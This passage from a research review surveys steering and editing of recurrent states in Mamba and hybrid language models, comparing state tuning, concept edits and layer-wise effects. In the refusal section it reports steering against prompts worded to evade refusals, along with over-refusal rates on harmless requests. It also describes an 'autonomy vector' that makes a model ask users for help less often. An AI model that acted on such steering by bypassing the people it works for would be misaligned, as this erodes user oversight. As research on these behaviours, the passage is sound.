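Adding a constant to two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged, but multiplying both by 5 makes it five times as large, so multiplication could in principle strengthen a model's response to context. However, the experiment tested the model's general ability, not whether its behaviour depended more on context.

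Steering improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven recurrent or similar models and six benchmarks. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, the average score rose from 72.6% to 78.3% in the smallest Mamba but only from 85.1% to 86.8% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. The instruction-following result is unclear because Mohan and colleagues report a gain of 17.5% on IFEval, but in their comparison of layers, next-token accuracy on that benchmark is 72.5% both with and without steering. The method also changes more than three quarters of the subspaces in the layer, so it is less targeted than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

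### Training the state

Methods that train the state directly give a clearer test of fading. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, showed that in a simple recurrent layer, a trained prefix can do nothing except change the state from which the text starts. Its effect shrinks with every token, as the single push does in the table. Their alternative adds a trained vector h′ each time the layer reads its state:

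ŷₜ = yₜ + cₜ h′

Because h′ does not enter the next state, it neither fades nor builds up in that layer. Its effect still depends on the token that reads it, through cₜ.

In Mamba 130M, the average score on a set of language-understanding tests was 68.6 with prefix-tuning, 77.4 with a trained initial state and 78.5 with the offset. On writing database queries, the scores were 39.7, 51.8 and 57.4, respectively. These results are consistent with fading, but the methods also differ in what they can represent, so fading may not explain the whole gap.

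However, a push that fades can still have a large effect. In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) trained one initial state for each recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid with 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. Training on about 48 correct solutions to programming problems raised accuracy on new problems from 48.8% to 72.2%. In a direct comparison, the initial state raised accuracy by 23.5 points and an offset at every token raised it by 27.1.

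On Young's measure, the initial state's influence on the output had decayed to 0.03% by the end of the prompt. Yet in 23 of 27 newly solved problems, the model's answer differed from the old one at the first character. This could happen if the two most likely openings were nearly tied, so that a tiny bias changed the choice and the rest of the solution followed from the new opening. Refusal is similar, since changing the first word can change the whole reply, but this effect would help less with a behaviour that must respond to something the user says later.

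The right strength also varied between designs. Falcon-H1 7B, another hybrid, needed its initial state scaled about ten times as strongly as Qwen's, and scaling it too strongly reduced accuracy below the baseline.

*State Soup* (Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2024) examined the recurrent states of Mamba 2.8B after it processed examples of simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, and found that the states clustered by task. Averaging eight states, each from four examples, worked as well as processing all 32 examples in a row, or slightly better. An average does not preserve the order of the eight groups, so the state must have held something general about the task, as a steering vector does.

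Ordered text was harder. Pióro and colleagues split passages in two, processed the halves separately and added the resulting states, after reducing the first by as much as it would have decayed while the model read the second half. In a single recurrent layer, this exactly reproduces the state from reading the whole passage. The full model predicted the next part of the text better from the combined state than from the second half's state alone, but worse than after reading both halves in order. The combined state lacks the computations on the second half that depend on the first, which adding two separately computed states can't supply.

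### Does the model compute from an edited state?

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested this more directly in Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They estimated how small changes to the state affect the model's final activations, which gave them a direction in the state for each word. In Mamba-2, they could often recover an intermediate step from the state but not from the residual stream. For arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, recovery of intermediate results scored 0.80 from the state and 0.46 from the residual stream, on a scale from 0 to 1.

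To replace one concept with another, they changed the state x to

x + |x·a| (b − a)

where a and b are the directions for the old and new concepts, each of length one. The absolute value matters because x·a can be negative. Without it, the edit would then push the state away from the new concept.

Editing the state alone could change which country the model named when asked for one. The harder test used prompts where the model had to infer a country and then answer a question about it. If the edit changed Brazil to Mexico, for example, the answer should become "Spanish", but the model often answered "Mexico". The edit made the word more likely without making the model apply the next step to it. In the state-tracking experiments by Shih and colleagues, later moves did apply to the edited state, but those transformers had been specially trained to write out each state.

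Some edits redirected the answer, but success varied with the model and where the edit was made. In Mamba-3, an edit that redirected the answer when applied to the state alone could fail when the residual stream was edited too.

### Refusal without attention

Refusal is easier to control, as it is in transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan took difference-in-means vectors from the outputs of the recurrent blocks in Falcon-Mamba 7B and added them throughout the reply. On harmful prompts worded to get around the model's refusals, unsafe replies fell from 98% to 5%. But the model also refused 86% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 12%.

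Steering only when a detector judged the prompt harmful kept the lower rate of unsafe replies and brought wrongful refusals back down to 12%. But the detector had been trained on the same kind of harmless request as this test used, and the system refused 46% of a harder set. The dependence on context came from the detector rather than the steering vector, since returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked just as well as steering.

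They also tested whether selective memory was responsible for refusal. A classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts by the step size Δₜ, but holding Δₜ constant left refusal unchanged. Refusal, at least, does not seem to require a step size that responds to harmful prompts.

### Hybrids have two kinds of memory

Hybrids complicate the question of position because they store a steered prompt in two ways. *RidgeFill* (2026), a method for processing prompts faster, illustrates the difference with approximation errors. In an attention layer, an error in one token stays in that token's keys and values, while in a recurrent layer the errors from all tokens go into the shared state. Steering vectors should behave the same way.

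*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) compares steering at different positions in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could ask the user for help or use other tools, such as web search. The table shows the average number of tool calls per task with an autonomy vector applied at a fixed strength.

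| Tokens steered | Requests to the user | Other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Prompt and reply | 0.12 | 2.10 |
| Prompt only | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Reply only | 0.74 | 0.32 |

Steering only the reply had no statistically clear effect. Yap concludes that processing the prompt determines whether the model will act, and that the recurrent state carries this information forward.

The first half of this is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the recurrent state, because the attention layers also store the steered prompt and the experiment had no pure transformer for comparison. In Gao and colleagues' tests on transformers, reply tokens tolerated much more steering than the prompt did, so the steering strength used here may have been too low for reply tokens. Steering that begins after the model has generated its first word may also come too late in any architecture.

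Vectors for four other traits, including deference and persistence, mostly changed the same willingness to act without asking, so they provide little evidence about whether steering can control more specific behaviours in a hybrid model.

There is little evidence on cross-token behaviours in either recurrent or hybrid models. Of these studies, only the 2024 one tested sycophancy, and none measured how the effect of steering at a user's claim fades as more text follows. According to the equations, this fading is where recurrent models should differ most clearly from transformers.

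A hybrid model would allow a direct test of which memory matters. A researcher could process the same prompt with and without steering, then combine the recurrent state from one run with the KV cache from the other before the model replies. If the steered behaviour appeared with the steered state but not with the steered cache, that would support Yap's explanation. The opposite result would show that the effect comes through the attention layers.
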